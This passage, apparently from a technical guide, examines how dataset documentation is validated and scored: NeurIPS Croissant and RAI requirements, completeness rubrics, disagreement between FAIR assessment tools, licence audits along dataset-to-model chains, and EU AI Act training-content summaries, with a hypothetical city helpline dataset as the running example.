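| The required RAI fields are present | Schema | None, because the city filled in all eight |
| Software can generate records within a reasonable time | File | Renamed column and wrong checksum |

Large datasets can exceed the time limit. One published version of the validator's code allows ten minutes for each record set, reads only its first record and reports a failure as a warning. To load `examples` within that limit, it would have to download the helpline's 46 GB archive at more than 600 megabits per second. On a slower connection, the check would time out before detecting the wrong checksum.

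NeurIPS states that it follows the standard Croissant specification, but its list of required fields for 2026 is different.

| Field | Croissant 1.1 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| `@context`, `@type`, `conformsTo`, `name`, `url`, `license`, `distribution` | Required | Required |
| `description` | Required | Not on the list |
| `creator` | Required | Not on the list |
| `datePublished` | Required | Not on the list |
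| `recordSet` | Optional | Required |

Some of the differences have plausible reasons. Authors who submit anonymously cannot name the creator, and a dataset to be released only after acceptance has no publication date yet. The absence of the description from the list is harder to explain, especially as NeurIPS counted missing descriptions among the gaps in 2025. FAIR² gives another list of Croissant's required properties, which includes the description, record sets and a checksum but not the creator or the date.

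Requiring `recordSet` improves on the specification, because software cannot load the data records without it. But the same version of the validator's code does not enforce the requirement. If a file has no record sets, the validator reports that it found none to validate and marks the check as passed. Authors who use Hugging Face should check for record sets themselves, since some of the metadata records it generates have none.

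An author who follows the specification and adds at least one record set will satisfy both lists. An author who follows only the NeurIPS list should add the missing fields before making the dataset public, or the record will not conform to Croissant.

NeurIPS may reject a submission without review if the Croissant file is invalid or the data are inaccessible. A submission with missing RAI entries is flagged during review and may be rejected. NeurIPS may also remove an accepted paper from the conference and its proceedings if the dataset is not public by the final deadline.

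Vanschoren and colleagues let authors fill an RAI field with a pointer to their own paper "when needed", a looser condition than the one in the hosting guidelines. A validator that checks only whether the field is filled would accept even a pointer to an appendix that doesn't exist. A stricter validator could flag entries that contain only a pointer, so that a reviewer knows to open the paper.

By early December 2026, NeurIPS had not published figures for the 2026 round. They will almost certainly show far more RAI entries than in 2025, because authors now risk rejection without them. That increase alone would not show that authors had examined their data more carefully. To find out, NeurIPS could have people compare the entries in a random sample of records with the papers and the data, and count how many are specific, how many are pointers and how many amount to "none".

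## Measuring completeness and quality

Completeness is the share of applicable items that the documentation addresses, correctly or not. NeurIPS, for example, could measure it by counting how many of its 2026 records have all eight RAI entries. Most large studies of dataset documentation report completeness because it is quick to measure. Judging whether the entries are accurate and specific enough to use takes longer, and readers of the same documentation often disagree.

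### A completeness score for the helpline

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2023), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, propose a checklist called the Documentation Test Sheet. It has 39 fields in six groups, mostly taken from the datasheet questions. A rater marks a field 1 if the information is there, 0 if it is missing, and NA if the field does not apply to the dataset. The presence average leaves out the fields marked NA:

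```
presence average = fields marked 1 / (fields marked 1 + fields marked 0)
```

For the helpline's record, with the strong answers to the NeurIPS entries, a strict rater might reach these results.

| Group | Score | Missing | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 2/3 | Who funded the dataset | |
| Composition | 9/14 | Pay of the people who produced the data, summary statistics, three kinds of statistical analysis | |
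| Collection | 5/7 | Pay of the people who collected the data, ethical review | |
| Processing | 1/3 | Pay of the annotators, other ways to process the data | |
| Uses | 3/3 | | Earlier uses, links to papers that use the data |
| Maintenance | 2/5 | Contact details, a permanent identifier (DOI), how to contribute | Corrections, older versions |

The total is 22 out of 35, a presence average of 0.63. Four fields do not apply because the dataset is new.

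Another rater could score the same record differently. Three fields each cover both who did the work and what they were paid. The record mentions the agency workers and helpline staff but not their pay, so a rater who accepts half an answer would get 25/35, or 0.71. A rater who marks the four inapplicable fields 0 would get 22/39, or 0.56. All fields also have equal weight, so the city loses as much for a missing DOI as it would for saying nothing about consent.

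### What the early counts found

Rondina and colleagues scored the documentation of the 25 most popular datasets on each of four platforms: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI Machine Learning Repository. They collected the data in 2023 or earlier, and read only the page where people download each dataset. Very few of the 100 datasets scored above 0.5. While 95% of the pages described tasks for which people had already used the data, only 2% named uses to avoid. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had any information on consent.

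Some fields depended heavily on the platform.

| Information on the page | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| Recommended splits | 92% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Links to papers or systems that use the data | 92% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Licence and terms of use | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

Rondina and colleagues explain that information is usually present where the platform's metadata form has a place for it, and almost absent elsewhere. Differences this large are unlikely to come from authors' habits. Venues seem to have a similar influence. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) reports that 65% of NeurIPS dataset papers discussed limits on generalisation, compared with 8% of papers in data journals. A platform that wants publishers to name discouraged uses could therefore start by adding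 a field for them to its form, although this does not guarantee useful answers.

The paper gives UCI's score for summary statistics as 1.00 in the text but 0.00 in the table. The overall figure of 0.50 supports the table, because Hugging Face scored 0 and the other two platforms scored 1. If UCI had scored 1, the overall figure would be 0.75.

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) used a simpler test in a larger study from the same period, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. They examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 and found that 7,433 had a dataset card with any text in it. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had complete cards, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

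This does not show that a good card attracts users, because the creators of a popular dataset may have more help with writing, or more users who complain about gaps. Software counted a card as complete if it found the exact titles of the template's five sections, with some content under each. The section for additional information could perhaps be completed with just the template's suggested line thanking whoever uploaded the dataset. A careful account of biases under a different title would not count. In the 100 most popular cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of the text.

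Most of the popular Hugging Face datasets in one study had complete cards, but few of those in the other had even half the fields. The main reason is probably that one study checked for five headings and the other for 39 pieces of information, although their dates also differ a little. A completeness figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list of items checked.

### Newer counts

Hugging Face has grown greatly since then, and the newer counts mostly cover simple tags. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports figures for 554,300 datasets on the platform. Data type, such as text or images, was available for 78.3% of them and storage size for 91.0%. Only 12.9% had a task tag and 10.2% a language tag. The language figure understates how complete the documentation is, because some datasets, such as collections of satellite images, have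 no language to tag. A presence average would mark such datasets NA.

Al Attrach and colleagues retrieved a Croissant record for 85.7% of the 497 papers accepted to the NeurIPS 2025 datasets track, though this shows only that the records exist. Zhang and colleagues found a familiar imbalance in the data cards of their 2026 collection, which covered technical details most fully and gave little information on privacy, legal matters and limitations.

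*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), the largest recent count, covers models. It scored 97,940 component lists that software had generated from Hugging Face model pages. Model card documentation was among the weakest categories. It also had the strongest correlation with the overall score (0.888), partly because it counts towards that score.

### Separating a mention from evidence

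A scorer can learn more by marking bare mentions and detailed answers differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) did this for 100 model cards, grading superficial statements lower than substantive information. For datasets, *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) presents 143 questions with four possible answers: "not applicable", "no", "yes", and "yes with evidence or justification".

One question is whether the documentation mentions that people consented voluntarily. If the helpline's record stated only that callers could object, the answer would be "yes". If the city also reproduced its notice, it would be "yes with evidence", and readers could check whether the notice gave callers a real choice. Hutiri and colleagues stress that even the highest mark rates only the documentation, and that an auditor must still judge the dataset.

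They examined 114 datasets that contain human voices, which makes this the closest study to the helpline's case. Because they assumed that many of the datasets would lack detailed documentation on these subjects, they grouped their 143 questions and gave a dataset credit for a whole group if its documentation satisfied any one question. For example, one "yes" to any of the nine questions on consent was enough. Even so, licensing and ownership was the only ethical category that more than half the datasets covered. The documentation of datasets scraped from the web or derived from other datasets mostly left out consent and privacy. Crowdsourced datasets did better, and just over half mentioned payment, but usually only whether workers received any.

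### A rubric for human raters

Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, took their criteria from archives and libraries, where staff have long experience of keeping records usable. Their rubric has 19 elements in five groups, covering scope, ethics and reflection, the data pipeline, data quality and data management. For each element, raters first decide whether the documentation passes a minimum standard, then grade it against a standard of excellence as "none", "partial" or "full".

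The helpline would probably meet the minimum standard for reliability by explaining what its recordings represent. The higher standard requires a way for others to verify this, which would be hard to provide because only the city has the unedited recordings.

Raters often interpreted the elements differently. For one dataset, three raters graded the higher standard of reliability as "none", "partial" and "full". The rater who chose "full" relied on the maintenance plan and the DOI, which help keep a dataset available, but archivists use "reliability" to mean that data accurately represent the facts they describe. In another case, two raters failed a dataset on interoperability because its documentation did not explain how it would fit into other people's work, while a third gave it full marks.

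Over four rounds with 25 datasets, the share of ratings that disagreed fell from 32% to 7%. Bhardwaj and colleagues improved the instructions between rounds, but they acknowledge that the raters may have improved through practice. In the last round, the raters also read each other's evaluations and could change their own, so the 7% does not measure how well people new to the rubric would agree.

*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, dropped the element on integrity and applied the other 18 elements to 30 more datasets from 2021 to 2023. The best dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. No dataset passed on environmental footprint, which required a measurement, or on "context awareness", which required the authors to reflect on how their own position had shaped the data. Without those two elements the highest possible score was 89%,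 so the best dataset met nearly all the other standards. Whether a low score reflects poor documentation depends partly on whether one thinks machine learning researchers should provide such information.

The median pass rate fell from 78% for 2021 datasets to 61% for 2023 datasets, even though NeurIPS had added requirements. The sample included only about ten datasets a year, so the evidence of a decline is weak, but there is no sign of improvement either.

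An evaluation took about an hour on average in the later rounds. At that rate, having one rater evaluate each of the 1,995 submissions to the 2025 track would have taken about 2,000 hours. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a dedicated documentation reviewer, initially only for flagged papers.

### Language models as judges

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* proposes using a language model for some of this work. Its rubric, DataRubrics, has ten dimensions: data sources, annotators, novelty, the creation process, usefulness for a task, annotation guidelines, quality assurance, coverage of human languages, coverage of other symbol systems such as those for molecules, and code. Raters choose labels instead of giving a single grade, and a dataset can have several labels in one dimension, for example if both people and a model annotated it. For each label, the rater must give a reason and cite a passage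 in the dataset's paper.

The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply the rubric to papers from several conferences. They also had experts annotate 100 NeurIPS papers from 2022 to 2024, and a second expert checked each annotation. The researchers then used the model's output to re-examine 100 of these human judgements and concluded that 26% were wrong despite the second expert's check.

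This suggests that people miss details in long papers and a model can help find them. But 26% is not a reliable error rate, because the method depends on where the human and the model differ.

| Human label | Model label | Likely result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The researchers find the error |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Nobody notices the error |
| Right | Wrong | Someone has to reject the model's answer, or a correct label becomes an error |

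The second case is a serious concern. Many of the human errors confused annotations by people with annotations by a model, and the researchers found similar confusion in the automatic evaluations. Errors that the human and the model both made would not be included in the 26%. The third case could push the figure the other way, because the model supplies a plausible reason for each label. In CroissantMiner, the answers that volunteers approved depended heavily on which model drafted them. A better test would have a new expert label a random sample, including cases where the human and the model had agreed, without seeing any earlier answers.

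Another design limits what the model does. In *From FAIR to AI-FAIR Metadata-First Infrastructure for AI-Enabled Science* (2026), an agent collects evidence about a dataset and rates each item on a checklist as "meets", "partial", "does not meet" or "not applicable". A short program then averages the ratings, so the same ratings always give the same score. The ratings can still be wrong, but the system keeps the evidence for experts to review, and a reviewer can correct a rating and recalculate the score.

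### How far FAIR tools disagree

Many research funders and publishers want data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, or FAIR. These principles concern how easily people and software can find, obtain and combine data, not fairness towards the people in the data. *An Evaluation Framework for the FAIR Assessment tools in Open Science* (2025) covers 22 tools that assess datasets against the FAIR principles. Some are questionnaires, and nine work automatically from an input such as a web address.

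F-UJI is one of the best-known automated assessment tools. According to *FAIRness and data quality assessment of urban air quality monitoring datasets*, it applies 17 core metrics, each with one or more practical tests. For instance, it checks whether a dataset has a recognised persistent identifier that leads to a working page. The helpline dataset has no DOI, so it would probably lose points on this check. In the 2025 evaluation, F-UJI took 90 seconds to run, and understanding its output took another seven and a half minutes.

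*AgentFAIR* (Chen and Pai, 2026) ran existing tools on 50 geographical datasets from ten repositories and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of a dataset's scores across tools averaged 15.0 points and reached 30.3. For example, scores of 45, 60, 70 and 80 from four tools have a standard deviation of about 15. A funder that required a score of 65 would accept or reject a dataset with those scores depending on which tool it used.

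Earlier comparisons also found that FAIR evaluation tools disagree. *A comprehensive comparison of automated FAIRness Evaluation Tools* (Sun, Emonet and Dumontier, 2022) found significant differences between three tools on three public datasets. In *Automatic transparency evaluation for open knowledge extraction systems*, one collection of linked data about COVID-19 scored 1 for accessibility with FAIR-Checker, 0.4 with FAIR Evaluation Services and 0 with F-UJI.

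The tools differ because the FAIR principles leave room for interpretation. *FAIR EVA* (2023) notes that F-UJI tests reusability more fully, while FAIR Evaluator concentrates on interoperability and accepts more kinds of link between datasets. Scores from different versions of one tool can also be hard to compare. *COVID-19-related research data availability and quality according to the FAIR principles* used a version of F-UJI with a maximum of 22 points, whereas *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset* reports a score of 21 out of 26.

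Sometimes a tool cannot read a dataset's page. *The Dataset Friction Framework* (Pidduck and Modigliani, 2026) describes a weather dataset that scored only 42% because its website blocks automated visitors. Huber, who works on F-UJI, also warns in *Opportunities and limitations of applied FAIR evaluation of data sets* (2025) that access restrictions can falsify the results. Someone should therefore open the page before blaming the publisher for a low score.

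FAIR scores can also differ between assessments. The hospital dataset scored 93% in its creators' own assessment, fully meeting 13 of 15 indicators and partly meeting the other two. F-UJI, which uses different indicators, gave it 80%.

Chen and Pai's system uses 13 language-model evaluators, one for each part of the principles, and another model to check their evidence. It agreed with the majority of experts on 82% of 195 judgements and gave the same rating in repeated runs 89% of the time. These results are promising for a system that costs about five cents per dataset, but the comparison with experts covered only 15 datasets.

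OSTrails' *Documentation* uses shared catalogues of tests, metrics and scoring algorithms. Two tools that use the same entries should at least differ less in what they measure.

Even an undisputed FAIR score is a poor measure of how easy the data are to use. Pidduck and Modigliani describe a dataset that scored 92% but still caused users considerable trouble, which they studied using more than 18,000 support requests to a European weather centre. Some of that trouble comes from deliberate choices, since a provider may delay releases or require registration to keep a free service affordable.

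### How a score can rise while the information does not

Suppose a funder now requires a presence average of 0.80 and the city wants to reach it quickly. The table starts from the helpline's 0.63 and assumes the rater accepts any mention of a topic in new text.

| Change to the documentation | New score | What a reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the three statistical analyses as not applicable | 22/32 = 0.69 | Nothing |
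| Add "Everyone who worked on the data received appropriate pay." | 25/32 = 0.78 | Almost nothing, because there are no amounts |
| Add "To contact us or contribute, visit the city's website." | 27/32 = 0.84 | A little, if the reader can find the right page |
| Shorten the entry on biases to "Callers heard a notice and could object. There may be demographic bias." | 27/32 = 0.84 | Less than before, because the problem with the notice's language is gone |
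| Publish the exact wording of the notice | 27/32 = 0.84 | The evidence needed to judge consent |

The city passes the threshold by writing two vague sentences and marking many items NA. It then loses no points for removing its most useful warning and gains none for publishing the notice. With TEDI's four answer options, the notice would at least raise the mark from "yes" to "yes with evidence".

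Kaggle's usability rating, a score out of 10 on each dataset's page, has a similar weakness. Publishers earn credit for completing items such as a subtitle, tags, a cover image, a licence and column descriptions. Column descriptions would help researchers use `calls.csv`. A cover image would also raise the rating, but it would add no information about the calls.

Accurate information can lower a score. Chen and Pai rate licence information from 0 to 3, giving 1 for free text and 3 for a standard licence in machine-readable form. The helpline's first record could have earned a 3 for CC BY 4.0, although that licence was wrong for the hold music. A sentence that explained the exception correctly might have earned only a 1. Since the total combines 13 ratings, the correction would lower the city's total by about five points out of 100.

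Some increases of this kind reflect real improvements. *Assessing the use of HL7 FHIR for implementing the FAIR guiding principles* compared two versions of the same emergency-department data. The original was 63% FAIR and the version in FHIR format was 86%. Software can combine the FHIR version with other hospitals' data more easily. But the conversion alone adds no information about how staff recorded patients' symptoms, so reading the score as a measure of data quality would be misleading.

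Language models have made completeness scores a poor way to reward effort. In 2023, a dataset card with text in every section usually meant that someone had spent time on it. A model can now fill every field in a few minutes for a few cents, and the text will pass any check that only tests whether fields are filled. The scores are still useful for finding gaps.

Funders and conferences would do better to publish the result for each field than set a threshold for the total. A reader who cares about consent can then look at that field and ignore a missing DOI. Raters should also have to justify every NA, and someone should check a random sample of the filled fields against the data. For the helpline, checking the biases entry alone would show that it no longer mentions the 960 calls in other languages.

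## Checking whether declared licences are true

A licence entry can pass a schema check and count towards a completeness score but still be incomplete, unsupported or false. The helpline's first record was incomplete because it left out the hold music. An entry is unsupported if nobody can find evidence that the rights holder agreed to those terms.

Suppose 1,000 of the 12,000 calls described in the first record came from a charity's advice line. The charity shared them under CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use, but the city overlooks this and publishes the whole dataset under CC BY 4.0. The record passes every schema check, and a company that sells call-routing software downloads the calls in good faith. The company would at least have had a reason to ask if the licence field had been empty, which was the most common gap in the first NeurIPS records of 2025.

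### Labels, texts and inherited conditions

A licence label is a short name, such as "MIT" or "CC BY 4.0", in a metadata field. The licence text is the legal document that grants permissions and sets conditions. The MIT licence, for example, lets people copy and sell a work, but their copies must include the licence text and the copyright notice. CC BY 4.0 allows a link to the licence text in place of the full text.

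A source's licence conditions should carry over to whatever people make from it. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, mostly require people to keep notices and give credit. Share-alike licences require adapted versions to have the same terms. Some newer licences for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL, prohibit particular uses, and developers have to pass those prohibitions on with their applications. Someone who combines several sources can do only what all of them allow, so the helpline company has to follow the charity's terms for the charity's calls.

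Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, point out that nobody knows whether a trained model legally counts as an adaptation of its training data. If it doesn't, a share-alike condition on a dataset may not apply to the model. The law is clearer for an application that includes a copy of a model, because courts have already enforced similar conditions for ordinary software.

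### The first large audit

Mahari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and machine learning researchers, audited 1,858 text datasets that developers use to adapt language models to particular tasks. They searched manually for the licence that each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. Between 69% and 72% of the datasets had no licence listed on these sites. The manual search reduced the share without a licence to 31%.

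The results for Hugging Face show two different problems.

| Licence the auditors found | Datasets | Label allows commercial use | Label restricts use | No licence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows commercial use | 856 | 176 | 3 | 677 |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 432 | 122 | 93 | 217 |
| None | 570 | 164 | 11 | 395 |

Mahari and colleagues report that Hugging Face's labels were too permissive for 27% of the datasets, but this figure includes the 217 restricted datasets with no label. The more dangerous cases are the 122 restricted datasets whose labels allowed commercial use, or 28% of the restricted ones. Contributors had often applied the licence for a project's code to its data.

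Some of these 122 labels may be defensible. The auditors treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms are a contract, and it is unclear whether they bind someone who downloads a dataset that another person generated.

Even the licence chosen by a dataset's creators may not match the terms of their sources. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, extended the audit to more kinds of data, including 95 speech datasets. Non-commercial licences covered 26% of the hours of speech, but 78% of the hours had a source that restricted commercial use.

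Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, traced such sources automatically. They started from 3,612 popular datasets and found another 13,817 datasets, models, websites and tools in their histories, for a total of 17,429 items. Of 2,852 datasets whose own terms allowed commercial use, only 605 (21%) still seemed safe to use commercially after the researchers considered their sources.

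They score each item from 1 (highest risk) to 5 (lowest risk) on criteria such as permission to modify the data. The combined score takes the worst result for each criterion:

```
combined score = sum over criteria c of
                 weight(c) × lowest score on c among the dataset and all its sources
```

One risky source is therefore enough to lower the score of a large dataset. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, has an MIT label and is low-risk by itself, but it moves to the highest risk class because its sources include crawled web pages and GPT-4. The 21% depends partly on how risky one considers crawled text, a question courts are still deciding. The researchers also found licence terms for fewer than half of the 17,429 items.

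### Permissive labels without licence texts

A team at Queen's University in Canada carried out three further audits. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues looked for licence texts in 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. They found no separate licence file for 96.5% of the datasets. This figure overstates the problem because it includes datasets under Creative Commons licences, for which a link is enough.

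The team then looked more closely at items labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, whose terms do require copies to include the licence text. They searched licence files, notices and README pages.

| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with one of the three labels | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Full licence text present | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Text and copyright notice present | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

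By coincidence, the share of these 1,015 datasets without the full text is also 96.5%. The datasets and models are on Hugging Face, where publishers enter a licence as metadata, while the applications are on GitHub, where developers customarily add a licence file. As with completeness scores, the platform's design seems to matter more than how careful individual authors are.

These figures measure how often the licence text is missing, not how often the declared licence is wrong. The duty to include the text applies to people who copy a work, so a researcher who writes "MIT" on their own dataset is probably not breaking any rule. But anyone who then copies the dataset has no notice to pass on and may be unable to tell who granted the permission.

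Even when a dataset had both the licence text and a notice, only 16 of 58 links to models preserved the notice. Of the 2,104 links from fully documented models to applications, 121 did. The dataset sample is small, and the application result is harder to interpret because the team identified applications by code that loads a model. Such code can download the model from Hugging Face when it runs, in which case the application's repository doesn't contain a copy that needs a notice.

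### How restrictions disappear downstream

The other two audits compare licence labels along the chain from dataset to model to application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected metadata on 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, and linked popular models to 136,375 GitHub repositories. It counted a conflict when the downstream licence was incompatible with the upstream one. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) traced 232,270 complete chains and checked whether the type of licence stayed the same.

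| Link | Links in conflict (September 2025) | Licence type kept (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 65.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 86.4% |

Licensing problems look worse between model and application in the earlier audit, but between dataset and model in the later one. Differences between the samples probably explain much of this. In the earlier audit, 84.9% of the conflicts between models and applications involved a model under a machine learning licence and an application under a permissive one. The later audit covers only models that list their training data, which many companies that use machine learning licences do not disclose.

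The conflict rate also depends on which compatibility rules are used. When the team applied the European Union's table of compatible licences to the same links between models and applications, the rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%, because that table doesn't account for machine learning licences. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, found a conflict in 52% of the chains they studied, but they count an MIT application that uses an Apache 2.0 model as a conflict, whereas the Canadian team puts both licences in the same permissive group.

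In the July audit, 62.3% of chains passed through at least one item with no known licence. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the team counted the label "other" as unknown, and some publishers use it for their own terms. It is a share of chains rather than datasets, and a popular dataset belongs to many chains. For example, ImageNet-1K, a standard image collection, reached 1,709 applications through 243 models. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence followed an unlicensed dataset, so a few publishers could fix much of the problem.

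Researchers disagree about what a missing licence means. Mahari and colleagues argue that the dataset's publisher has imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the dataset as open to commercial use, depending on the country and their tolerance for risk. Jewitt and colleagues start from copyright law's default, which is that the rights holder keeps all rights. The second reading is safer for anyone planning commercial use.

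Even when every item in a chain had a known licence, restrictions rarely reached the application. Share-alike licences did so in 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%), and no restrictive type exceeded 7%, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences. This contrast exaggerates how carefully people treat permissive terms, because about 91% of the repository licences in the 2025 audit were permissive. Most permissive labels would therefore have reappeared on the application even if no developer had checked the upstream licence. A developer may also choose MIT for their own code without claiming that it covers the model.

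Some licence labels have no basis. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label until a Danish rights group had it withdrawn in 2023. In a later case against Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, so the label offered no protection. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

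### What these audits miss

An audit can follow a chain only if publishers disclose it. In August 2025, 136,890 of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face (7.1%) listed at least one training dataset. If the call-routing company publishes a model without mentioning the helpline, that model is among the other 92.9%. Nobody knows whether the licences declared for those models are more or less accurate.

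The 2025 and July 2026 audits also accept each dataset's label without checking it. They would record the helpline's CC BY 4.0 as a permissive licence, and if the company's model and a later application also had permissive labels, they would count the licence as preserved along the chain. To detect the error, someone has to trace the data to its source, as Kim and colleagues did, and read the charity's terms.

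### Checking the helpline's licence

The company can do this in four steps. Software can help with each of them, but none is fully automatic.

| Step | What software can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Find the text | Follow the link and recognise a standard licence | The publisher confirms who granted it and whether it covers the data or only the code |
| Trace the sources | Follow declared sources and search public pages | The publisher names sources that no public document mentions |
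| Compare the terms | Apply fixed rules to standard licences | A lawyer interprets custom terms and unclear words |
| Flag conflicts | Issue a warning and suggest compatible licences | A lawyer judges the risk, and the source's owner can give permission |

The first step is easy here because the record links to CC BY 4.0. The company should save a dated copy of the dataset's page in case the city changes the terms.

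For the second, a program can find the charity's calls at once if the record lists them under `prov:wasDerivedFrom`. Otherwise it has to search papers and web pages. Kim and colleagues tested their software on 216 datasets, comparing the sources it found with lists agreed on by five legal experts. They calculated the score by dividing the number of sources on both lists by the number on at least one. Suppose the helpline has three sources: the city's calls, the charity's calls and the hold music. A checker who lists the first two and wrongly adds the department directory scores two out of four, or 50%.

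The software averaged 81%, compared with 64% for lawyers working alone. It took 53 seconds and cost $0.29 per dataset, while a lawyer took 40 minutes and cost $207. This is good evidence that software can find public documents, but it can't find a source that the city never mentioned. LG AI Research says in *About NEXUS*, the page for the resulting database, that attorneys also check the findings and that it cannot guarantee their accuracy. The company should therefore ask the city directly whether all 12,000 calls came from its own helpline.

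Once the company has both licences, it can compare them term by term. Wang and colleagues express each term as "can", "cannot" or "must", and flag a conflict if the downstream licence is more permissive than the upstream one.

| Term | Charity's calls, CC BY-NC 4.0 | Helpline dataset, CC BY 4.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share copies | Can | Can | No conflict |
| Use commercially | Cannot | Can | Conflict |
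| Credit the creator | Must | Must | No conflict, but the city has to credit the charity |

Their software uses language models to extract such terms from licence texts. It scored 88% on open-source licences and 89% on AI licences, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned terms. Standard licences have fixed wording, so an expert can write the rules once for reuse, which is safer. Language models are more useful for a first reading of custom terms, such as a letter from the charity.

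LicenseRec, the rule engine from the 2025 audit, then looks for a licence compatible with all the sources. It found one for 78.0% of the conflicts between datasets and models and 86.4% of those between models and applications, though the owners might not want to adopt it. For the helpline, such an engine could suggest CC BY-NC 4.0 for the whole dataset, which would resolve the conflict but bar new commercial users from the other 11,000 calls. As with the hold music, the city would do better to move the charity's calls to a separate archive or remove them. It could also ask the charity for permission to share them commercially.

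None of this helps the company if it has already trained its product on all 12,000 calls. As Jewitt and colleagues note, changing a model's licence cannot remove a non-commercial restriction on its training data. The company can ask the charity for permission or, if the city can identify the 1,000 calls, retrain without them. To keep selling the product in the meantime, it needs a lawyer to judge whether the charity's terms apply to the model in each country where it does business.

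## Meeting legal disclosure duties

The company that trained its product on the helpline calls may have a legal duty to document them, but the city does not, because the main disclosure laws apply to the makers of models and AI systems, not to publishers of datasets. However, the company can often find the information it must disclose only in the city's documentation.

### The EU's public summary

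Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes the form, which mixes tick boxes, dates, lists and prose.

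| Item | Form of the answer | What a validator could test |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text, images, audio and video | One of three ranges for each | Whether the provider ticked exactly one range |
| Latest date of collection | Month and year | Whether the date is valid |
| Languages | Prose | Whether there is any text |
| Large public datasets | Names and links | Whether the links work |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Yes or no, and the types of media | Whether a "yes" comes with a type |
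| Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages | Names, dates, and prose about their behaviour | Whether there is a name and the dates are in order |
| Most-crawled websites | A list of domain names | Whether the entries look like domain names |
| Data from users | Yes or no, and prose | Whether a "yes" comes with a description |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no, names of models, and prose | Whether a "yes" comes with a model |
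| Respect for opt-outs, and removal of illegal content | Mostly prose | Whether there is any text |

The Commission kept the required detail low to protect trade secrets. The middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), a 10,000-fold range. Providers do not have to disclose the mix of sources, and must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of their public data of the same type. If the 12,000 helpline recordings average four minutes each, they total 800 hours, and a provider would have to name the dataset only if the provider's public audio came to less than about 26,700 hours.

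The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used particular works.

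### A completed summary

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market. A program could find several problems in it without information about the training data.

The template has only "yes" and "no" boxes for whether the provider has licensed content from rights holders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and explained that its partnerships may cover both showing content to users and access to archives. A schema check would reject the extra box, but the explanation is more informative than a tick. However, OpenAI does not say plainly whether it paid for training data.

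The template requires a list of the top 10% of crawled domain names by amount of content. OpenAI names no domains and instead describes kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources". A simple pattern search for addresses like `example.com` would show that the domain names are missing.

OpenAI's list of large public datasets may also be incomplete. OpenAI ticked text, images, video and audio for its public datasets, but the only large dataset it names is text from Common Crawl. If no public image dataset exceeds 3% of the image total, there must be at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3% make only 99%. The same applies to video and audio. The list can be complete only if OpenAI used at least 34 public datasets of each of these three types.

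In the boxes on user data, OpenAI ticked "no" for training on interactions with GPT-6 Astra and "yes" for training on interactions with its other products, which it identifies as ChatGPT and Codex. The "no" is defensible, since nobody had used the model before its release. But anyone using a program to filter summaries by the first box would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained on conversations with a chatbot.

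### How other summaries compare

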